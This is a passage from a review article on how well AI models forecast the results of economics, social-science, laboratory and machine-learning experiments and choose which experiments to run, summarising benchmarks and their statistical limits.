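The models' stated uncertainty was also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and GPT-5.1's contained it 65% of the time. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so a range's width gave some indication of how hard the result was to predict. The forecasts were only slightly exaggerated. A line fitted to Astra's forecasts and the results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean no exaggeration. The slope for Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of machine-learning results was similar, at 0.80. The doubling found with GPT-4 may therefore come from simulating participants, from using an older model, or from both.

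To guard against leakage, Vivalt gave the models no web access and excluded papers whose results had come out early through talks, abstracts or news stories. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers in the test but recognized some from the excluded papers, which suggests this check works. Even when Vivalt removed up to about half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast best, the models predicted the results better than the average effect from the remaining papers did.

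Some plans contained results from pilot studies, which a model could have copied. Three of Astra's 21 papers had such plans, and they supplied 611 of its 862 questions. Without those papers, Astra's error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the average of the other papers, so its advantage was about the same.

Human forecasters did not answer these questions, so the results can't show whether Astra forecasts better than an economist. The studies may also have been unusually easy to forecast, because Vivalt chose ones with detailed plans, and models tended to do better when the plans were longer.

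A typical Astra forecast is informative, but researchers can still learn a lot by running the experiment. Astra's root-mean-square error is about 0.15 SD, compared with 0.20 SD for predicting zero effect every time. It therefore seems premature to ask, as Vivalt does, what economists gain from running studies whose results models can already forecast so well.

### Realistic answers, wrong effects

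Researchers often test a simulation by checking whether its answers look like those of real people. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, argue that this resemblance is little evidence that the simulation predicts treatment effects correctly. For example, suppose real people score an average of 60 without a treatment and 62 with it. A simulation that gives averages of 50 and 52 has unrealistic answers but predicts the right effect, a 2-point increase. One that gives 61 and 60 has more realistic answers but wrongly predicts that the treatment lowers scores.

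Li and Ji had three models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action, and compared them with simple regressions fitted to real data. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of individual people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points, close to the regressions' 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of how much the interventions changed people's answers were off by about 9 points, compared with 4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between error on individual answers and error on the interventions' effects was 0.10.

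When Li and Ji showed the models real answers from similar people, the simulated answers became more realistic, but errors in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine cases. Claude 3 Haiku's error in predicting how many trees people would earn through a tedious task rose from 8 to 44 points. The models also seemed to predict people's actions from their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and doing the task was only 0.11 in the real data, but 0.39 in one model's simulated data.

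The critique is convincing, but it doesn't undermine the results from Vivalt or from Ashokkumar and colleagues, because both compared predicted effects with measured ones. It is a bigger problem for work that tests only realism. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, on 170 of the experiments and tested it on the other 40. For each condition, they measured the distance between the distributions of simulated and real answers. Fine-tuning cut this distance from 0.205 to 0.151, compared with 0.174 for GPT-4o and about 0.125 for a fresh sample of real people.

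That improves realism, but Kolluri and colleagues did not report whether the model predicted effects better. In another test, a different small model trained on some of an experiment's treatments and then predicted answers under the others, and the distance fell by 71%. But most treatments change answers only slightly, so a model could do very well on this test by learning how people usually answer the question and ignoring the new treatment.

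Much of what fine-tuned models learn may also be specific to the studies they were trained on. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) tested one of the models trained on SocSci210 and compared its average answer to each question with the human average. The correlation was 0.91 for studies used in training and 0.50 for new ones.

Li and Ji tested only small, fairly old models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), so the error rates they found probably don't apply to the best current models. But newer models can still get one effect right and another wrong in the same experiment. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate a study in which people were told that 79% of Americans think the public should try to fight global warming. The message changed real participants' beliefs about other Americans by 0.35 SD but barely affected their own willingness to speak up (0.007 SD).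 Sonnet came close on willingness to speak up (0.028 SD), as a prediction of zero would have, but its simulated change in beliefs was only 0.065 SD. Researchers therefore can't correct simulations just by halving every effect, because that would make underestimates like this one worse.

### Experiments on groups

Group experiments are especially expensive because researchers must bring several people together for each observation. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated three published experiments on foreign-policy decisions. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost rather than lives saved. For each group, copies of GPT-4o with different profiles talked in a shared chat and then each gave a decision. In some groups all members were equal, while in others advisers spoke to a leader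 who decided.

The simulated effects pointed in the same direction as the real ones in five of six group comparisons. Random guessing would do at least this well 11% of the time, so this is limited evidence. The experiments also tested well-known biases, and their results appeared in 2022, so GPT-4o's training data could have included the results or earlier findings on the same biases.

The simulations did not help predict which participants would respond most. Zhu and colleagues checked 108 ways in which an effect might depend on a participant's characteristics. The human and simulated data agreed in 91 cases, but only because neither showed a clear difference. Of the remaining differences, six appeared only in the human data and eleven only in GPT-4o's simulated data.

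Zhu and colleagues also tested whether simulations improve estimates from a small human sample. With a quarter of the human data, the best use of the simulations reduced the average error from about 0.086 to 0.085. When the human sample overrepresented certain types of people, adding simulated data reduced the error in only 41% of trials and increased it on average. The simulations are therefore more useful for deciding which group experiment to run than for replacing some of its human data.

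Simulated participants can also be too cooperative to show the benefit of a treatment that helps real people cooperate. Shao and colleagues found this problem when they simulated five-person discussions in which each member knew different facts. In the real experiment, an AI facilitator led groups to share 2.9 more facts out of 30. Sonnet's simulated groups already shared 27.2 facts without a facilitator, so they could not gain 2.9 more, and the facilitator added only 1.0. A Mistral model predicted that the facilitator would make groups share fewer facts.

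### Telling similar treatments apart

A model can have a very high correlation across many studies and still be useless for choosing among the treatments in any one of them. Suppose a hospital runs three studies on missed appointments, each with three versions of a treatment:

| Study | Real drop, in percentage points | Forecast drop |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a text message | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 |
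| Timing of a phone call | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 4.2, 4.0, 3.8 |
| Size of a refundable deposit | 6.8, 7.0, 7.2 | 7.2, 7.0, 6.8 |

The correlation across all nine treatments is 0.99, because the model correctly predicts that deposits work better than phone calls and phone calls better than texts. Within each study, however, it ranks the versions in reverse order of effectiveness, so the version it ranks first is always the worst one.

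More generally, suppose a share w of the variation in both forecasts and results comes from differences between studies. Then

overall correlation = w × correlation between studies + (1 − w) × correlation within studies

If w were 85%, the correlation between studies were 0.9 and the correlation within them were 0.3, the overall correlation would be 0.81, the same as GPT-4's. These inputs are invented, and the real ones could be higher or lower.

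The best evidence on predicting the effects of similar treatments comes from megastudies, which test many treatments at once, usually aimed at the same goal. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies covering 606 effects and found lower correlations than in the main archive. Some of this drop is unavoidable because a narrow range of effects lowers correlations, as it does in grant review. Expert forecasters did about as well as GPT-4, which suggests the task is hard for experts too.

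Vivalt's results don't show whether the model can distinguish between treatments in the same paper. A model that predicted only the typical size of the effects in each paper would also beat the average from other papers. Researchers could test this by comparing each forecast with the average effect in the same paper.

### Choosing which study to run

Current models should be most useful for an early choice between very different approaches, such as texts and deposits. For choosing among ten wordings of a text, even a correlation of 0.3 would help little. By the formula used for machine-learning ideas, the model's top choice would on average beat a random wording by 0.46 standard deviations, measured across the wordings. Testing two random wordings and keeping the better one would gain more, if the trials were large enough to identify it. A megastudy that tests all ten wordings is a much safer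 way to find the best. Where people have already made forecasts, a researcher should add the model's forecasts rather than replace the human ones, since Bickley notes that the two together were more accurate than either alone.

Li and Ji recommend using simulated effects only to suggest or screen ideas for human studies. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) also treats exploratory research separately when it sets out what makes a simulation valid. A screening mistake can still be serious, because nobody will discover that a rejected treatment would have worked.

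Vivalt suggests concentrating on questions where the forecast is uncertain and the answer could change a decision, so the treatment with the largest forecast effect isn't always the one most worth studying. Suppose the hospital will adopt a new text if it cuts missed appointments by at least half a percentage point. For one text, the model forecasts a drop of 1 point, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 1.2. For another, it forecasts a drop of 0.6 points, with a range from −1 to 2.2. The first text looks better, but a trial of it would probably just confirm what the hospital already plans to do, while a trial of the second could easily change the hospital's decision.

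Someone looking for a rare large success might instead rank treatments by the top of the forecast range. In Vivalt's data, ranking by the 90th percentile instead of the average forecast replaced 21% to 40% of the questions in the top tenth. But these ranges describe the result a study will report, so they also include sampling error. A small trial can have a wide range even if the true effect is fairly certain, and ranking this way would then favor small trials over promising ideas. To use forecasts this way, researchers would need to ask separately for the uncertainty about the true effect.

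## Can models predict the results of experiments in the life and physical sciences?

In biology, chemistry and physics, models predict some results very well and others worse than chance. In a test from November 2026, the best AI agent's rankings of laboratory experiments had an average correlation of 0.478 with the measured results. Models are also bad at judging which of their predictions to trust, though human experts did this very well in one test.

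### Picking out the real abstract

Models did far better than experts on an early test called BrainBench. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues built it from recent neuroscience abstracts for *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). Each item paired a real abstract with a copy whose results they had altered, and models and neuroscientists had to pick the real one. On average, models were right 81% of the time and neuroscientists 63%, where guessing would score 50%.

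Luo and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the wording of the two versions of an abstract, and counted the version it predicted better as its choice. The models didn't reason about the experiments in words. A model could therefore do well by recognizing how neuroscientists usually write up their findings, without working out what the experiment would show. An edited sentence may also fit the rest of the abstract slightly less well than the original.

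Recognizing typical findings is still a kind of prediction, because most experiments give fairly typical results. But this approach would fail on the surprising results that researchers would most like to know about in advance. Also, a scientist planning an experiment doesn't have a set of abstracts that includes the correct one.

### Predicting results without tools

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used a harder format. It drew 405 questions from biology, chemistry and physics papers that appeared after March 2025. For each question, the models were given a description of an experiment and had to predict its result. In one, they had to predict which of two species of capuchin monkey would better tolerate company while eating and which would be better at opening puzzle boxes. The 15 models had no web access. The newest, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, came out in late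 2025.

The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and the experts 20%.

| Format | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (162 questions) | 27% | 36% | 34% | 29% |
| Free-form (131) | 22% | 22% | 18% | 17% |
| Numerical (112) | 9% | 13% | 14% | 13% |
| All (405) | 20% | 25% | 23% | 21% |

The experts did no better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which had three or four options. Gemini 3 Pro beat the experts by about 20 questions, which could be luck, especially since it was the best of 15 models.

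Nearly all of that lead comes from chemistry, where the experts scored 9% and Gemini scored 26%. The two scored about the same in biology and physics. Sehwag and colleagues tried to match experts to questions in their own specialties, but those who answered chemistry questions included people from zoology and educational technology, so practicing chemists might well have done better.

Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised their accuracy by about 3 points on average. Background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered it.

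### Knowing which results are predictable

Sehwag and colleagues also asked experts and models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts' predictions were right about 5% of the time when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time when they gave the highest. The models' predictions were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

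This difference matters more than the difference in overall accuracy, because a laboratory could act on predictions that are right 80% of the time but not on ones that are right 20% of the time. However, the experts can have given the top rating to at most about a quarter of the questions, since they were right on 80% of that group but only 20% of all the questions.

One of the published answers shows how an expert could tell that a result was predictable. The question asked for a ratio measured in collisions between gold nuclei. The expert knew that an earlier run at the same detector had found about 0.4, answered 0.4, and rated the result very feasible to predict. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. The answer cites specific figures from earlier papers, so at least some experts seem to have consulted the literature. The models couldn't do this, which may explain part of the contrast between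 them and the experts.

The models scored higher on questions that experts had rated as predictable, so some results were easier to predict. Their confidence also reflected difficulty to some extent. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence was 3.8 for multiple-choice questions and 2.2 for numerical ones, which it got right much less often.

How researchers measure confidence may matter too. On BrainBench, models were right more often when one abstract was much less predictable to them than the other, so this difference may carry information about their reliability that their stated confidence doesn't. Newer models gave fairly accurate ranges in Vivalt's test of economics forecasts, so *SciPredict*'s finding that accuracy didn't rise with stated confidence may not hold for current models or other fields.

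### Ranking laboratory experiments

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, tested agents that could search the web, install scientific software and run simulations for up to eight hours. In each task, the agent was given descriptions of real experiments and had to rank them by result. In one, it ranked 13 versions of a chemical reaction, differing only in one additive, by how much product they gave. The 100 public tasks came from papers published between January 2025 and August 2026, and the 16 private tasks came from unpublished experiments at partner laboratories.

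The means below are adjusted for which tasks each agent completed. The last column gives the share of tasks on which the agent scored higher than 95% of random rankings.

| Agent | Public tasks scored | Mean rank correlation | Above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 0.421 | 47% |
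| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 0.393 | 47% |
| Seven others | 94 to 100 | 0.227 to 0.315 | 34% to 37% |

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have few scored tasks because a safety filter for biological risk stopped most of their runs. They completed no medicine tasks and very few in biology. Opus 5.5 also came first on the 28 tasks that every agent completed, but 20 of those were in materials science. The differences among the top six agents could also all be due to chance, so Opus 5.5's first place is weak evidence that it would be the best assistant for a biologist.

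With a correlation of 0.478, a model's top pick from ten experiments would beat an average experiment by about 0.74 SD, according to the formula used for machine-learning ideas. A chemist would gain less than this by testing two random conditions and keeping the better one, but more by testing three and keeping the best. An Opus 5.5 run cost about $24, so it could be worth using when each experiment takes a week, but it would add little in a laboratory that can screen dozens of conditions overnight.

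These scores don't show how predictable laboratory work is in general, because Tu and colleagues chose most of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's scores in a pilot. They also compared the agents with random rankings rather than with chemists or biologists, so the results don't show whether an experienced scientist would do better.

Since the agents had web access, some might have found the published answers. The rules forbade looking for the original study, and Tu and colleagues searched the records for signs that any agent had done so. In 110 of 1,300 runs, a search or other tool returned something that identified the study. Those runs scored about 0.05 higher than comparable ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

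The private tasks are better evidence because no agent could have found or memorized their results. Among the agents with at least nine scored private tasks, the average correlation ranged from 0.206 to 0.405. Twelve of the thirteen agents did significantly better than random rankings. The averages are very uncertain because there were so few tasks, but they show that agents can predict some unpublished results.

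More computation didn't help GPT-6 Astra. At maximum effort, it typically ran almost five times as long as at medium effort and cost an average of $66 per task instead of $10, but scored 0.022 lower. The data rule out a gain of more than about 0.03. The model's first complete ranking, about a quarter of the way through the run, was already as good as its final one. More reasoning had helped the strongest models forecast machine-learning results, so the two kinds of prediction, or at least the two tests, differ in this respect.

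### Why the agents fell short

Agents relied heavily on simple rules of thumb. When experiments differed in a number such as temperature or concentration, they often assumed that the result would steadily rise or fall with it. A quarter of their rankings followed such a number almost perfectly, while 11% of the measured orders did. In one task on how a strain sensor responds at four temperatures, ten of the thirteen agents ranked the results in order of temperature and scored 0.22 or -0.22. Opus 5.5 modeled the contacts between grains in the sensor's film and scored 0.98, although its report described the results at three of the temperatures as nearly tied.

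This rule of thumb is probably right more often in ordinary laboratory work than in the test. Tu and colleagues avoided experiments whose results rose or fell steadily with one variable, because those would have been too easy to predict.

The agents also calculated things that were convenient to calculate but didn't determine the result. One task asked them to rank eight molecules by fluorescence yield, the share of absorbed light that a molecule gives back as light:

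yield = emission rate / (emission rate + rate of other losses)

A molecule's yield depends on both how fast it emits and how fast it loses energy in other ways, so ranking molecules by emission alone can give the wrong order. For example, a molecule that emits at a rate of 2 and has other losses of 8 has a yield of 20%, while one that emits at a rate of only 1 but has other losses of 0.25 has a yield of 80%. Four of the thirteen agents ranked molecules mainly by the strength of emission and scored between -0.50 and 0.17, while five that considered the losses scored between 0.55 and 0.88. All thirteen had run quantum-chemistry calculations for at least 4.7 hours.

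A longer calculation can't fix this kind of mistake, which is probably why extra effort helped so little. Tu and colleagues conclude that the agents lack scientific judgment rather than technical skill. That fits most of their evidence, but some failures were technical. In one task on polymerization, one agent built the molecule in the wrong three-dimensional form, and another left out hydrogen atoms despite a software warning that they were missing.

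Different agents also tended to make the same mistakes. Their rankings correlated with one another at 0.52 on average, but with the measurements at only 0.33. If their errors were unrelated, the rankings would correlate with one another at only about 0.33², or 0.11.

Noisy measurements could also explain some of this pattern, since agents might agree on the true order while the experiment recorded it badly. For noise to explain all of it, repeating the experiments would have to give results that correlated with the first ones at only about 0.21 (0.33²/0.52). That seems very unlikely for experiments that specialists had picked for their reliable data and clear differences. Most of the agreement must come from shared assumptions, so a second agent's support for a ranking is much weaker evidence than it seems.

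The agents' own estimates were little help in spotting bad rankings. In 63 reports, an agent stated the correlation it expected to achieve. These estimates were 0.20 too high on average and barely correlated with the actual scores (0.13).

### Recognizing strong evidence

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adjust their predictions by the right amount when given new results. They used real biological data to build 96,000 hypotheses, such as that a certain drug makes a certain gene less active in one type of cancer cell. The models received up to 16 results from related experiments and estimated the probability that a direct test supported the hypothesis.

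Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 would give the true one the higher probability about 75% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But their probabilities were not much use as they stood. Igoe and colleagues scored them with the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, and neither model did significantly better than that.

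Part of the problem was that the models' probabilities were too low overall. Igoe and colleagues had designed the test so that exactly half of the hypotheses were true, which is unlikely to match real biology, where most drugs don't affect most genes. A low starting probability may therefore be sensible outside the test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration slightly but made them worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones.

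The models also overreacted to individual results, which is harder to explain by the artificial balance. Qwen3, a small open model, overreacted most when answering without reasoning. Its estimates shifted by about eight times more than the outcomes justified. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. On the drug data, Opus 5 also gave more weight to genome-wide summaries than to specific measurements that biologists considered more relevant.

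Igoe and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0, on examples of the same task. The best version ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 82% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.177. When they trained a version on two of their three kinds of data and tested it on the third, its probabilities stayed reasonably well calibrated but it lost much of its ability to rank hypotheses, so calibration seems to carry over to a new area more easily than knowledge does.

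### From predictions to laboratory choices

A model that weighs evidence well could help researchers decide which experiment to run. Igoe and colleagues tested this with 16 experiments whose results they hid. A system chose one experiment at a time, and they measured in bits how much its result reduced uncertainty about the hypothesis. Going from 50% confidence to certainty is a reduction of one bit. They used Ibis0 to estimate how informative each experiment would be, by simulating its possible results and calculating how far each would shift the model's belief. The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 when they simply asked a model to choose and 0.023 for a random choice.

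The paper's figure of 2.5 times the efficiency comes from this comparison, but it overstates the trained system's advantage. A version of Ibis0 also measured how much each experiment had revealed, so the choices and the scoring were based on the same view of the evidence. Over a longer series of experiments, the system reached the right conclusion only slightly faster than Opus 5. The experiments had also all been completed beforehand, so a bad choice had no real consequences.

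Tu and colleagues cite four AI systems, Virtual Lab, Co-Scientist, Robin and Biomni, whose hypotheses or designs held up in laboratory tests. This shows that some AI suggestions are worth testing. But each system's developers chose its problems, so the systems' successes can't be compared. The successes also don't show how accurate the systems' predictions were in general, because laboratories rarely test the options that a system ranked last.

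### Why the results differ so much

The question format explains much of the difference in models' scores. On BrainBench, which offered two options per question, models closed about 62% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. On the multiple-choice questions in *SciPredict*, Gemini 3 Pro closed at most 15% of that gap, and accuracy fell further when Sehwag and colleagues asked for the same answers in free form.

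Scores on numerical questions depend on how close an answer must be to count as correct. When a paper reported no uncertainty, Sehwag and colleagues often allowed a margin of about 10%, so one answer had to fall between 7.2 and 8.8 decibels. Another question accepted anything from 0.0002 to 0.0042 seconds, a twentyfold range.

How good a model looks also depends on what it is compared with. A model that scores 25% can look superhuman beside experts who score 20%, even if some of those experts were working outside their field. In the rankings, chance is much harder to beat on small tasks. With fewer than seven experiments to rank, an agent needed a correlation of at least 0.71 to be clearly better than random, so failing to beat chance there may only reflect the small number of experiments.

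Scores are also noisy on small tasks. On one task about an underwater adhesive, five runs of GPT-6 Astra scored between 0.24 and 0.98, largely because the runs ordered three layouts differently.

Agents tend to predict results better when existing theory ties them closely to the experimental setup. In two of the private tasks, agents ranked the same family of battery electrolytes, once by conductivity and once by the range of voltages the liquid can withstand. All thirteen agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95 on conductivity, probably because it depends largely on well-known properties of the solvent, such as how easily it flows. On voltage range, the average score was -0.35. This doesn't prove that the agents had the theory backwards, because there were only eight liquids to rank, and agents that all used the same irrelevant rule could easily get such a score by chance.

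The agents could not check before the experiments whether a rule applied. A chemist could often find out by measuring a few of the liquids first and comparing the results with the agent's ranking. If the ranking is badly wrong for those liquids, there is little reason to use it to choose which others to test.

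## Can models choose which questions and experiments to pursue?

The best model of late 2026 uses its experiments more efficiently than human experts do when it is given a fixed problem and a clear score. The evidence is much less favorable when models also have to choose the question. They often propose the obvious next step, and graders mostly don't prefer their questions to those of a leading researcher.

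### Separating the ideas from the code

An agent can fail at research because it chose a poor experiment or because its code didn't work. To test only the choice of experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model being tested acts as the researcher and describes each experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results without suggesting what to try next. The researcher keeps designing new experiments based on these reports until it has used 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip or five days have passed.

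The eight tasks involve developing AI models. They are private, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. In it, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small model trains on this selection, and its score depends on how well it predicts new text in each language. All the languages count equally, but the pool has only 12 million tokens of Zulu, compared with about 1.5 billion of Chinese. A good researcher might test how many times the model can train on the same Zulu pages before it stops learning from them, or check which pages are mostly menus and spam.

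For comparison, 24 experts did the tasks with the same coding agent and the same limits. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and they spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field before starting. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt at each task became the standard for the models.

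### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much computing a model saves:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

If the best expert uses all 40 hours and the model reaches the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes behind the expert, the multiplier instead compares the times they took to reach the model's final score. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of 0.07, so the best expert would have needed less than three hours to get as far as o1 did in 40.

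The table also gives each model's final score, on a scale where 0 is a deliberately weak solution and 1 is the best expert's result.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
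| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best expert | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table that clearly beat the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers vary greatly between them. The comparison favors the experts in one respect, because it sets the average of a model's six runs against the best of about three experts. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while an expert's run cost $9,123, mostly in salary.

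Jaffe and Sherburn estimated the figure of 2.3 partly indirectly. Once a model passes the expert's best score, comparing it directly with the expert shows how quickly it reached that score but not how much it improved afterward. They therefore compared Opus 5.5 with Opus 5, and used other models' results to convert the result into a comparison with the expert.

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, but its final score was only 14% higher. These figures are consistent because progress slows towards the end of a run, when even a small increase in score takes many hours of computing to gain. Suppose an expert's score is 0.9 after 20 hours and 1 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1 after 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient, even though its score after 40 hours is only 10% higher.

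The two measures also show very different rates of improvement. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The final score has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. The faster trend matters to a laboratory that is short of chips, but the slower one is more relevant to a laboratory that wants results its experts couldn't reach at all.

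### How the models and experts worked

The experts handled noise better than Fable 5.1 did. Two training runs with identical settings can give slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped an experiment early because the idea looked bad. The experts usually changed one thing at a time and canceled about five experiments per run.

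Thinking for longer seems to help. Opus 5's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort and 1.29 at maximum effort. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It was 1.38 times as efficient as ordinary Opus 5, though that gain could be due to chance (0.86 to 2.18). This version often wrote down in advance what result it predicted and what would make it abandon the experiment.

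A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to use computing time to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models predicting the scores of 1,173 experiments from these runs had closed half the gap to the best achievable forecast. Better forecasts could therefore still save a lot of computing time.

### Is this taste or optimization?

One objection is that the test measures optimization rather than taste, because each task gives the model a number to improve and the model never has to judge whether that number is worth improving. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they don't measure the choice of problems and that progress so far has come from "shallow and moderate optimization". Their tasks also give feedback unusually quickly, typically within ten minutes.

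Fable 5 sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. It also found none among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. But the human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% modified one. The lack of invention may therefore have more to do with the tasks than with the models. A researcher with 40 hours of computing and a clear score has little reason to risk trying something new.

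To make the tasks more like ordinary research, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them. The models knew they would be scored but not how, so they had to build their own measure of progress. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06, though with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled its guess about the hidden test, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its own training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. The experts had seen the score, so these multipliers understate how the models would compare with experts who had not.

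Models did much worse on a test that required a new method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents had to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. So far the test covers only this technique, which people had already shown to work. Many human attempts to invent a training method would presumably fail too.

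The objection is right that "taste" is too broad a word for what the compute multiplier measures. Choosing experiments efficiently is still a valuable part of research, and the test measures it against real results instead of opinions. The problem is extending the trend to research as a whole. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into an existing forecast of AI progress, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that models improve as quickly at choosing problems as they do at choosing experiments.

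### The next experiment in a biology laboratory

Models also struggle to choose experiments in laboratory biology, where no single score measures progress. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from the records of real projects in drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives everything the laboratory knew at a certain point and has to commit to the next step. Its answer is then graded against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

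GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three agents met between 18% and 30%. Astra typically took five minutes per task, compared with 35 minutes for Opus 5.5. The agents interpreted the earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. Reilly and colleagues found that one-sentence hints helped, which suggests that the agents had the necessary knowledge but didn't apply it.

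The test treats the laboratory's decision as the right answer, although another experiment might have been just as good. Biologists who had not worked on the project might also disagree with the decision, so it's hard to say how poor a score of 41% is.

### Choosing among their own ideas

Kanke tested whether agents can tell which of their own ideas are best. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments inspired by each paper. They did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents. Before any experiment ran, they ranked the five and estimated each one's chance of meeting a target they had set. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the ones ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results. This design is unusually useful because researchers normally never find out how the ideas they rejected would have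 turned out.

The auditors and two other AI judges found 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that most researchers wouldn't think of. On one paper, the four larger models all began by checking the same argument in the same way, whether they worked alone or in teams.

The agents' top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the experiment that the agent had written first was the auditors' favorite about 35% of the time, and the difference of 3 percentage points could easily be luck (95% interval -8 to 15).

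The agents may still use some judgment in what they think of first, since the experiment they wrote first was the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would be. But the study doesn't show that ranking the experiments afterwards adds anything. The agents mostly kept the order in which they had written them, and they tended to write the obvious ones first.

The models also preferred safe experiments. Their first choices met the stated target 47% of the time, and their last choices 29%. Favoring safe experiments could be a poor way to choose, but the auditors partly shared this preference, mostly because experiments that met their targets gave clearer evidence. The auditors' favorite is therefore not a neutral standard for judging taste in experiments.

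The models differed greatly in the kind of experiment they proposed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two thirds of the experiments that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way. They also set stricter targets. Their sound experiments met these targets 25% of the time, compared with 52% for the Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, against their own targets. However, AI reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments.

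All of these judgments come from AI models, and Kanke had no judgments from human researchers to compare them with. The agents also knew that every experiment would run, so they may have put less effort into the ranking than if it had determined which experiments ran. Ranking hardly matters for experiments this cheap, though. A single agent's five experiments cost about $15 in total, including proposing them, so a researcher can run all five and put the effort into judging the results.

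### Is it a fault to differ from the crowd?

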